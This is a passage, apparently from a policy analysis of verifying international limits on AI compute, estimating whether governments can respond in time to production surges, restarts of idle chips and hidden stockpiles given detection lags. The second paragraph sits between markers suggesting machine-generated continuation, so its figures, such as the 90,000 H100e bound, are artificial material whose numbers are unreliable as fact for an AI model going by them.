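These answers depend heavily on the response time. If governments agreed on the consequences in advance and cut the response time to seven months, an observer with declarations could respond in time to all four kinds of production surge under the loosest limit. Under the strictest limit, seven months would still be too long for many restarts, because the lead time can be as short as six months. The parties would have to remove the idle machines or respond within about three months.

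A nine-month response to a stockpile works only if the stockpile is small. The agency's worst-case warning time is minus two months, meaning it finds the site two months after the run starts. The run would then have to last at least 11 months for the response to take effect in time, which limits the stockpile to about 90,000 H100e. Even that may be optimistic, because the agency might take far longer than two months to find a site of that size.
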